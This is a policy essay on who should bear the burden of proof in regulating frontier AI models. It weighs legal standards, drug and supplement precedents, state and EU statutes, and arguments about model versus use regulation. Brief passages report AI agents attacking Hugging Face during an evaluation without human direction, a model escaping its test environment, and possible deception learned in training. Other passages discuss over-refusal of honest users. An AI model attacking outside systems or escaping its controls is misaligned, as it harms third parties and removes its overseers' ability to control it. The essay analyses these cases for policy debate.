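# The Case for Making Regulators Prove That an AI Model Is Dangerous

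## What it means for the regulator to carry the doubt

A regulator-proves rule is a legal default that lets a company release an AI model unless the state shows that the model is dangerous. The opposite default, a developer-proves rule, forbids release until the company shows that its model is acceptably safe. The dispute concerns large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which a company trains once and then offers for thousands of uses. People disagree most about the most capable of these models, which come from a small group of companies called frontier developers. Many people fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its owner's control. Some of them want governments to license frontier models much as they license medicines. Critics of licensing want the law to treat every model as lawful until the state shows that it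 is dangerous.

Whether the regulator must prove danger or the developer must prove safety affects the outcome only when there is doubt. Hardly anyone would ban a model that all the evidence shows to be harmless, and few would defend selling one that is plainly dangerous. The disagreement is over which side should lose when testing ends without a clear answer.

### Burdens and standards of proof

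Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the burden of production. The burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker, who may be a judge, a jury or an agency official, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of production is the narrower duty to bring forward evidence on a point, and a different party can carry it. A law could require a developer to hand over every test it has run on a model and still leave the regulator to persuade a court that the model is dangerous. This distinction matters for AI because developers hold the models and run most of the tests.

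The standard of proof is how strongly the decision-maker must be convinced. American civil courts mostly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. For some serious civil matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital, they require "clear and convincing" evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The effect of the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. Suppose an official puts the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*, the law sets the standard of proof at *s*, and "acceptably safe" means "not dangerous". Under a regulator-proves rule, the official may stop the model only if *p* is at least *s*. Under a developer-proves rule, the developer may release it only if the probability of safety, 1 − *p*, is at least *s*, so *p* can be no higher than 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.9, the two rules give different results whenever *p* is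 between 0.1 and 0.9. If *s* is 0.5, they differ only when *p* is exactly 0.5. Someone who calls for "proof" from the other side without naming a standard therefore leaves most of the rule undefined.

In court, a party that carries the burden of proof and has no evidence loses, whatever the standard of proof, because the court does not treat a lack of evidence as a probability of one half. So the burden matters a great deal where evidence is scarce, even if the standard is low.

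### Thresholds, tests and the result that settles nothing

To prove that a model is dangerous or safe, someone must first define danger in a way that can be tested. The usual way is to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or a company's own policy requires action. A threshold for biology might be the ability to give a person with no laboratory training enough help to produce a known pathogen. The required action might be stronger safeguards, a restricted release or no release at all.

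An evaluation tests the model against the threshold. Testers generally choose tasks that stand in for the feared ability, since no responsible laboratory will let a model help make a pathogen as a test. They might ask it why a laboratory procedure failed, or see how far it gets in attacking a practice computer network. They then draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, by trying different instructions and giving the model software tools and many attempts. They may also use a version that its developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They compare the results with the threshold, or with a baseline such as what untrained people manage with an ordinary web search. Poor elicitation, or under-elicitation, makes a model look weaker than it is.

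A test for a dangerous ability can end in three ways. If the model completes hard, realistic versions of the tasks, the testers have good evidence that it has the ability. If, despite serious efforts to draw out its abilities, it fails even the easy steps that any dangerous project would need, they have good evidence that it is below the threshold. Often, though, a model does well on some tasks and badly on others, and nobody can tell whether the tasks it failed are the ones that would stop a real attacker.

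| How the evaluation ends | Regulator-proves rule | Developer-proves rule |
|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | The state may stop the model | The developer may not release it |
| Safety shown | The developer may release it | The developer may release it |
| Neither shown | The developer may release it | The developer may not release it |

The two rules differ only in the bottom row, where evaluations give no clear answer. If evaluations nearly always gave a clear answer, the choice of default would matter little, and the argument would be about where to set the threshold. As more results are unclear, requiring regulators to prove danger comes closer to a general permission, and requiring developers to prove safety comes closer to a general ban.

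### Two American precedents: drugs and supplements

American law already applies both defaults to products that can be sold in the same pharmacy. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. Since 1938 it has had to show that the drug is safe, and since 1962 that it also works, by "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. The statute requires the FDA to refuse approval if, among other grounds, it has insufficient information to determine whether the drug is safe. The company therefore bears the burden in the bottom row of the table, since the FDA can refuse a drug without finding any harm. The drawback is delay, and critics of the agency can name useful medicines that reached patients late.

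The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets manufacturers sell supplements without approval. To have a supplement ruled unsafe, the government must show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests. The government bears the burden of proof on every element of the case, and the court must decide the matter without deferring to the FDA. The long effort to remove the stimulant ephedra from the market was the best-known test of this arrangement.

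Even under the supplement law, a manufacturer that uses an ingredient new to the market since October 1994 must, with some exceptions, notify the FDA 75 days before sale and give its reasons for expecting the ingredient to be safe. This is a burden of production but not a burden of proof, because the FDA does not approve the notice and must still make the case for removing the product.

Neither regime fits AI well. A drug company proves its product safe for a stated use in stated patients, but a general-purpose model has no such list of uses and users. Supplement law relies on people having taken most of these ingredients for years, and a newly released model has no comparable history of use.

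### Who wants the state to prove danger

The phrase most often attached to the regulator-proves rule, that new technology is "innocent until proven guilty", comes from Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he contrasts two principles. The precautionary principle holds back an innovation until its creators show that it will do no harm. Thierer prefers the "proactionary" principle, also called permissionless innovation, which allows a new technology unless it is shown to be harmful. His main reason is that people learn what is wrong with a technology by using it, so a rule that forbids trial and error also stops them from discovering many hazards and how to fix them. He would deal with harms after the fact, through lawsuits, recalls and consumer-protection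 law.

Thierer allows exceptions to his default, accepting the most extreme precautionary controls where the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He includes autonomous weapons, and possibly some police uses of profiling algorithms. Because the list uses "or", on its face a catastrophic harm would qualify even if it were improbable. But he also says that critics must prove a risk through analysis that weighs costs and benefits, so whoever invokes the exception must show that it applies.

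A later formulation is stricter. In Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, Thierer recommends a regime that presumes innocence and "relies on actual evidence of harm". Evidence of harm is harder to get than evidence of danger. Taken literally, this standard would prevent a regulator from acting on a test showing that an unreleased model could plan an attack, because nobody would have been harmed yet.

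Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a different approach in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It declares that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, suits fast-moving technology better than static regulation or licensing. It would require companies that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research in the preceding three years to publish a safety framework containing capability thresholds, evaluation methods and criteria for halting training or release. It would also bar states for three years from placing new duties on developers in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and mental health.

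Ball's text does not change the burdens of proof in common-law suits. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that, more likely than not, the developer was careless and the carelessness caused the injury. So under a pure liability regime the victims carry the doubt, rather than the regulator or the developer, and after a catastrophe many of them may be unable to sue. The disclosure duty eases their burden by putting some of the developer's own standards on record before any harm occurs.

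The version with the most legislative success so far is called the "right to compute". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the state restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only when the restrictions are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply much the same test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The act defines computing resources to include algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware, and it covers restrictions such as tests and permits, so a state licensing scheme for models would have to meet the standard.

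The Act never mentions a burden of proof, but its supporters read one into it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, writes in *Communications and Technology* that such a law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". *Right to Compute Explained*, by Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, makes the same point. Under the Act, the state has to justify a restriction, which may cover a whole class of models. It would not have to show that a particular model is hazardous, and showing that would not always be enough. The Act does not override federal law, and an ordinary statute generally cannot stop a later legislature from passing a contrary one. Its examples of compelling interests include fraud, harmful deepfakes and the safety of critical infrastructure. The list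 is open-ended, but it does not include weapons or loss of control.

Other states have moved more slowly. Barkley and Chinault listed bills in Ohio and South Carolina as introduced. New Hampshire's House killed a constitutional amendment. Legislators then sent the statutory bill that followed to interim study instead of passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

Supporters of these different versions draw on the same four arguments:

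- Due process: the state should not take away a company's freedom to publish or sell its work without evidence and a fair hearing.
- General purpose: a model resembles a word processor or a web browser, so its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, and the law should pursue the misuse.
- Speculation: the worst harms that people fear have not happened, and guesses about them are a poor basis for restricting something useful.
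- Competence: regulators know less about models than the people who build them, and are likely to block good ones by mistake.

### Who wants the developer to prove safety

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, made the opposite case in 2023, when outside groups had begun testing frontier models before release. He thought people working on evaluations were starting to treat a model as safe if testers found no evidence of danger, which left a small team of outsiders responsible for finding it. Wasil wanted developers to present evidence of safety to a government body, or one the government approved, for review. He compared AI models to drugs. It is good that independent researchers look for side effects, he argued, but nobody would let a company sell a medicine merely because those researchers had not found any.

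An obvious objection to making developers prove safety is that nobody knows what proof would look like for a system whose inner workings its own makers do not fully understand, so the requirement amounts to banning frontier AI. Wasil granted that researchers had no concrete answer yet, but he thought companies should have to devise adequate tests and society should err on the side of caution until they did. The strength of the objection depends on the standard of proof. If developers must prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the rule may forbid every capable model. If they must show only that a model is more likely than not to be safe, or that they ran a specified set of serious tests and found nothing alarming, many models could pass. Similarly, a regulator who must prove danger beyond a reasonable doubt might never stop anything.

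People who agree with Wasil about the burden of proof disagree about which existing regulator to copy. Some would rather copy aviation regulators than the FDA, because an agency based on the FDA would inherit its reputation for holding back good medicines. Others answer that an AI regulator will face the FDA's dilemma anyway, since rejecting a useful model and approving a harmful one both hurt people.

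The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale start from AI that is already in use. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that regulating after the event has failed, because foreseeable harms have fallen on vulnerable people who had little chance of redress. They would make high-risk AI unlawful until its developer had justified it. To get a license, a firm would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, appropriate to its task, open to correction and free of discrimination. The proposal is partly modeled on European data-protection law, under which a company may not process personal data without a lawful basis and must be able to show that it has complied. Their demand is broader than Wasil's because it covers fairness and accuracy as well as catastrophe. It is also narrower, because it applies to high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets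 a job or a loan, where a firm at least knows what its system is for and can test it for that.

The idea has reached legislators too. Reason magazine, which opposed it, quotes a Hawaii bill that would have required "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers and allowed regulation even when the evidence was speculative.

This disagreement rests on an older one over whether to prevent harm or respond to it afterwards, which Justin Curl and Alan Rozenshtein survey without taking a side in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast to remedy, but it requires regulators to predict harms, and because AI has so many uses, their rules may be too broad. Responding afterwards lets the law develop from actual events. Developers pay for prevention first and usually pass the expense to their customers, whereas under a system of response,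 victims bear the losses first and must then seek compensation through slow and uncertain lawsuits. Curl and Rozenshtein expect any effective regime to combine the two.

### The law in December 2026

No American state licenses frontier models for safety, and the European Union does not require approval before release. Congress considered several bills on frontier AI in 2026. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute that relies mainly on disclosure by frontier developers.

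California's law is the only one of the three already in force. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company itself sets the capability thresholds. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by reference to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

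New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the act borrows California's size thresholds and much of its wording, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois goes a step further. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and filing it does not test the model's safety. From 2028, the developer must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements.

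All three states have imposed a burden of production. Developers must assess, write down and publish, and a state attorney general can penalize them for failing to publish, making false statements or breaking their own framework. To win such a case, the state would have to prove the breach. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, and proving danger alone would not be enough. A developer with inconclusive evaluations may release the model if its own framework allows it. Support for this compromise extends well beyond advocates of licensing. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise finds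 an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more information and power. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to notify the European Commission and assess and mitigate the models' systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a separate proposal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change these powers.

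The Act divides the burden of proof between providers and the Commission. It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that trigger extra duties if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a provider that disagrees must present substantiated arguments to the contrary. The Commission bears the burden when it wants to require new safeguards based on its own evaluation, which must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. That standard requires more than suspicion, and no court has yet applied it to the result of an AI test.

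## Defining what must be proved: a dangerous model or a dangerous use

A regulator that has to prove a model is dangerous must first say what it means by "dangerous", because that determines what counts as evidence. It could mean that the model can help someone make a pathogen, that its developer released it with weak protections, or that somebody has already used it to do harm. Many critics of licensing would police only actual misuse, because they think the danger lies in what people do with a model, not in the model itself. This reasoning, called the general-purpose argument, is a leading case against regulating models at all, and some critics also use it to decide who should carry the burden of proof.

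### Why a model might be neither safe nor dangerous

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that using a model can be harmful but training one cannot. He reasons that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it has effects only when someone connects it to a system that can do something. Because a model is general enough to attempt nearly any task, he argues, its developer cannot certify it as safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen will never serve a harmful purpose. He concludes that the law should pursue the person who misuses the model. In a later passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Howard preferred to compare models with web browsers, calculators and word processors. He wrote that if the makers of such tools were liable for misuse, only big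 companies with well-funded legal teams could make them.

A developer who cannot rule out every misuse might still prevent most of it by training the model to refuse harmful requests. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, tries to answer this objection, using phishing as its main example. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. The model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also prevent marketers from using it to write theirs.

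Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. So a model that refuses more requests will turn away honest users without stopping determined criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defenses at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also propose checks on the purchase of materials for bioweapons. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

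McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on frontier models typically also considers questions that aren't tied to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica makes a recent version of the argument in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) by comparing models with people. Everyone is capable of crime, he writes, yet the state does not lock everyone up as a precaution. A test before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, every setting and every tool, including tools that nobody has built yet. Stoica wants independent bodies to assess systems continuously in real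 use and would keep testing before release only as a baseline.

The comparison with people is weaker than it seems. People must qualify before they drive or practice medicine, which are among Stoica's own examples of well-governed activities. Time and attention also limit the harm that one person can do. A model is software, and as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, harmful activity by software can grow quickly enough to overwhelm society's defenses.

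### The burden of proof is a separate question

Critics conclude from this that the state should regulate uses of AI and not models, and that if it does regulate models, it must carry the burden of proof. Reason magazine combined the two conclusions in a single argument against AI bills in Hawaii and California, using both Howard's word-processor comparison and Thierer's presumption of innocence.

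The general-purpose argument alone does not show that regulators should bear the burden of proof. If danger depends on who uses a model and how, then somebody could do harm with any capable model. A developer could never prove otherwise, but a regulator who had to prove that harm was possible would always succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this when they discuss red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They say that the answer to whether people can misuse the model is always yes. If "dangerous" means only that somebody could do harm with the model, putting the burden on the state would give developers no protection.

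The burden of proof is meaningful only if regulators must prove something more specific than "this model is dangerous", for example that it adds a stated amount of risk in stated circumstances. That also narrows what a developer would have to prove if the burden were reversed. Howard is right that no company can certify a model for every purpose, but a developer could still be required to show that the risk from a particular release, with particular safeguards, is acceptable.

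Putting the burden on the state therefore needs another premise, about liberty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, they argue that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification the state needs. An intervention is more extraordinary if it rests on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A limit on releasing a model usually meets the first two conditions. These are serious reasons to require a stronger justification, but the first and third would apply equally to a product whose danger had nothing to do with its users.

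A rule aimed at uses can also put the burden of proof on the company. The EU's AI Act, as Stoica describes it, makes developers of "high-risk" systems document accuracy and robustness for an intended purpose before they sell them. Howard supported the Act's approach to high-risk applications, and wanted safety checks and audits before anyone could connect AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure. Existing rules and proposals cover all four combinations of target (model or use) and burden (state or company).

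| | The state must prove its case | The company must justify itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rule aimed at models | The European Commission requires new safeguards after its own evaluation | Wasil's proposal for official review of safety evidence |
| Rule aimed at uses | Prosecutors charge a person who used AI to commit fraud | EU checks on high-risk systems before sale |

### Whether policing uses is enough

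If rules on use could handle all the serious risks, regulators would never need to prove that a model was dangerous. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, doubts that such rules could, and he also disputes the common belief that they are less burdensome. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to work, banking, health care and other services. The bill's definitions were so broad that an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan count similar proposals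 in at least a dozen states. By their estimate, only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so a rule confined to those firms would reach far fewer people.

Defenders of use-based rules can answer that HB 1709 is the wrong kind of rule, because it demands paperwork from people who have done nothing wrong. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asks mainly for better enforcement of existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms. He notes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer without separately regulating how hammers are made. Prosecutors may need training and agencies may need to share more information, but ordinary users would face few new duties. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews is an existing use-based rule. *Why the DEFIANCE Act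 and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* supports the ban because it puts no duties on model makers, and because a model could hardly tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

This reply answers the complaint about paperwork but not the problem of volume. Ball agrees that punishing illegal conduct after the fact should remain the main tool. But if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to every one at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer might owe nothing and have little reason to prevent the next batch. Even a narrow rule on conduct also covers many more people than a threshold that singles out frontier laboratories, an objection that a reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, raised when Ball defended regulating conduct. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to identify both the harm and the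 actor best placed to prevent it. For fraud on this scale, that actor may be the company hosting the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would require hosts to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Rules on conduct also work only if there is a wrongdoer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models attacked the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, though no human had directed them to. Howard could answer that running a test is a use and that OpenAI was the user. But then the law would have to regulate what a developer does while building and testing a model, which he wanted to leave free. A law that applies only to products on the market might not cover the event at all. MLex (2026) reports uncertainty over how the EU's AI Act, which exempts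 research and testing before a model goes on the market, would treat a model that escapes from its test environment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay dealt mainly with misuse and said that its argument applied less strongly to accidents. A year later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they addressed catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of its developer or user with disastrous results. They called the risk speculative, partly because a system that misread its instructions would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face attack partly supports their view. The failure appeared before release, but it had already reached an outside company.

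For risks of this kind, it is reasonable to investigate the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that any tendency to deceive would arise in training, where users cannot see or correct it, and that users may be the victims. Jeremie Harris, who works on AI security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and compared chasing them through countless applications to a losing game of whac-a-mole (openparliament.ca). Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the middle position that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

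Policing uses has another weakness when a model's weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The developer usually cannot monitor those users, as Ball notes, and they can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. People who modify a model can also make it more capable, sometimes without meaning to raise the risk. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) think the original developer is unlikely to foresee every such change. Because nobody can recall the copies, a prosecutor who proves one harmful use may punish the culprit but cannot withdraw the model from anyone else.

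In their 2026 essay, however, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restricting a release gains little time. They would invest in resilience, such as security testing for hospitals and schools, rewards for reporting software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Howard adds that wide access lets more experts find threats and counter them. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, though he said this could change. But even a few months can be useful, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

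### Proving danger in context

To avoid having to prove danger, legislators have tried regulating models above a certain size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Earlier that month OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, almost certainly fell below the threshold yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also perform better when they have more time to work on an answer, which a measure of training doesn't capture. A regulator can use a size threshold to decide which models to examine, but a model above it may be harmless and a smaller one may be dangerous.

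Ball and Ramakrishnan would place legal duties on companies that spend heavily on frontier research, as Ball's draft statute would. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is often not a property of the model, and conclude from this that the law should oversee the developer's whole operation, including its security and its internal use of models. One can therefore accept the general-purpose premise and still support regulating developers.

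A regulator that brings a case against a model has to say what it is comparing the model with. Biology textbooks also help bioterrorists, so the charge has to concern marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what people could already do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* contrasts this with absolute risk, the total amount, and finds marginal risk generally easier to measure. Marginal risk can also differ greatly from one harm to another. A group that included Narayanan and Kapoor compared openly released models with existing tools and found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial added risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent.

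The result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose an untrained person has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous project without AI, each new model adds one percentage point, and the law lets the state act when a model adds five. The state could act on the fifth model if the comparison is with the world before AI, but it could never act if each model is compared with its predecessor, even though the chance reaches 11 percent after ten models.

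Developers have reasons to prefer the moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed historical standard is clear and consistent but could hinder development. GovAI found that some companies go further, with safety frameworks that let them weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, so the least careful developer can lower the standard for others. If a statute put the burden of proof on the state but did not specify the baseline, a developer could make the same argument in court, and any doubt about the right comparison would help its defense.

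The state must also prove the context in which a model is used, and the general-purpose argument makes that much harder. If danger depends on who uses a model and with what safeguards, the evidence includes the developer's records of what people ask, which accounts it has suspended and how often its protections fail. Narayanan and Kapoor think finding misuse in such records is far easier than training a model to refuse it, since an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each on its own. But they complain that developers disclose too little for anyone to know how well monitoring works.

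Developers also have an incentive to know less about their models. If a company built the best possible hacking system around its own model, it might learn that the model was useful to criminals and have no way to prevent them from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is better for the company never to find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same problem in any law whose duties begin when a model shows a dangerous property, because the developer can avoid the duties by not looking for the property. A rule that makes regulators prove danger has this flaw unless the law separately requires the developer to test and keep records.

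### One model, three charges

Consider a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer's own service. In testing, with its refusals removed, it gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. A regulator could write the charge in any of these ways:

- Capability: the model can give a person with no laboratory training substantially more help in producing the virus than existing tools can.
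- Capability with inadequate safeguards: the model can give that help, and the safeguards on the public version would not stop a determined novice from getting it.
- Use: a named person used the model in an attempt to produce the virus.

If the law itself names the virus and specifies how much extra help counts as substantial, the state would have to prove the following.

| What the state must prove | Capability | Capability with inadequate safeguards | Use |
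|---|---|---|---|
| The model can help with the steps that matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| The help substantially exceeds what existing tools give | Yes | Yes | No |
| The public version's safeguards would not stop a determined novice | No | Yes | No |
| A particular person tried to produce the virus and meant to | No | No | Yes |
| That person used the model | No | No | Yes |

Of the three charges, the capability charge is the easiest to bring before a model is released, because the state does not need a victim, a culprit or usage records. The state still needs a version of the model without refusals, which only the developer can supply. The general-purpose argument is strongest against this charge, because a developer that offered the model only to vetted vaccine laboratories, behind strong protections, would be as guilty as one that offered it to everybody.

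Adding safeguards to the charge answers that complaint but gives the regulator a third point to prove. Suppose an official is 75 percent sure of each point and the points are independent. The official can then be 56 percent sure of both points in the capability charge but only 42 percent sure of all three in the safeguards charge. If the standard is "more likely than not" and applies to the charge as a whole, the capability case succeeds and the safeguards case fails, even though the evidence for each point is equally good. The state also knows least about this third point. The developer knows how its filters work and what happens when they flag an account, and it can change them during the case. Ball observes that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly, so the version the regulator tested may be gone by the time of the hearing.

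Charging the user is an ordinary criminal case, and the state does not have to prove how dangerous the model is. If it also wants to hold the developer responsible, it has to prove that and, normally, fault and causation as well. The best evidence may again be the developer's logs. The state can bring the case only after someone has made an attempt, and with a contagious virus the harm may already be done by then.

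If the developer had published the weights, the capability charge and the safeguards charge would be almost the same, because a determined novice could download a copy whose protections someone had already removed. The use charge would be harder to prove, since no company would have a log of what the suspect had asked.

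## Finding evidence of harms that have not yet happened

A regulator can bring the capability charge before a model has harmed anyone, by asking a court to stop the product based on an account of how it might cause harm. Critics of licensing call such harms speculative, and many give this as a main reason for making the state carry the burden of proof.

### The case against acting on speculation

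No one is known to have started an epidemic with a model's help, so a regulator who fears one has to reason through a chain of steps. The model gives sound advice, a malicious person follows it, obtains the materials, grows the pathogen and releases it, and the disease spreads before doctors can contain it. If each of these six steps has a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain has about a 1.6 percent chance. If each has an 80 percent chance, the total is 26 percent. Two people who disagree modestly about each step can therefore reach overall estimates that differ about seventeenfold.

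Experienced forecasters disagree in much the same way. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

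The training-compute thresholds in European and Californian law are also partly guesses, since legislators did not derive them from any observed injury. The harms of restriction are much less doubtful. Delaying a model delays whatever people would have built with it, and most of those who lose out never learn what they missed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions also carry speculative dangers, since a failure or abuse by one organization does more harm when only a few control powerful AI. The advice to err on the side of caution therefore doesn't help, because catastrophes are imaginable with or without restrictions.

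Critics also worry that precaution could justify any restriction, because someone can always describe a disaster bad enough to outweigh any benefit, however unlikely the disaster is. If the regulator must prove its case, it has to offer evidence beyond the description.

### What "speculative" can mean

People who call a harm speculative may be making any of three claims, which do not stand or fall together:

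- The harm has never occurred. In 1975 no accident at an American commercial power reactor had killed a member of the public. Engineers could still trace the failures that would lead to a meltdown, and a government study put the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island.
- Nobody knows how probable the harm is. Dangerous microbes have escaped from laboratories, and investigators understand how, but no one has a reliable rate because laboratories do not report every accident.
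- Nobody has proved the causal path. By the mid-1950s epidemiologists had measured how much more often smokers died of lung cancer, well before biologists could explain how smoke produces a tumor.

Thierer's stricter formula, "actual evidence of harm", would require evidence that harm has already occurred. A record without harm is informative if it is long enough. When something has failed to happen in *n* independent and similar trials, a statistician can be about 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. A thousand runs of one model without harm therefore suggest a rate under 0.3 percent in those conditions. A model that finished training last week has no such record, and its predecessors' records help only to the extent that it resembles them.

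A regulator who doesn't know how likely a harm is can reduce that uncertainty by counting attempts as well as accidents. If the path to the harm is unproved, the regulator instead needs experiments on the separate steps. Because these experiments don't require a disaster, they are the natural evidence for a regulator who wants to act before one.

### What courts have required before harm occurs

American judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough to regulate a chemical. The best-known case concerns benzene, a component of gasoline that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Doctors had found leukemia in workers who had breathed far higher concentrations, but OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer,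 which required employers to reduce exposure as far as was feasible because nobody had shown any level to be safe.

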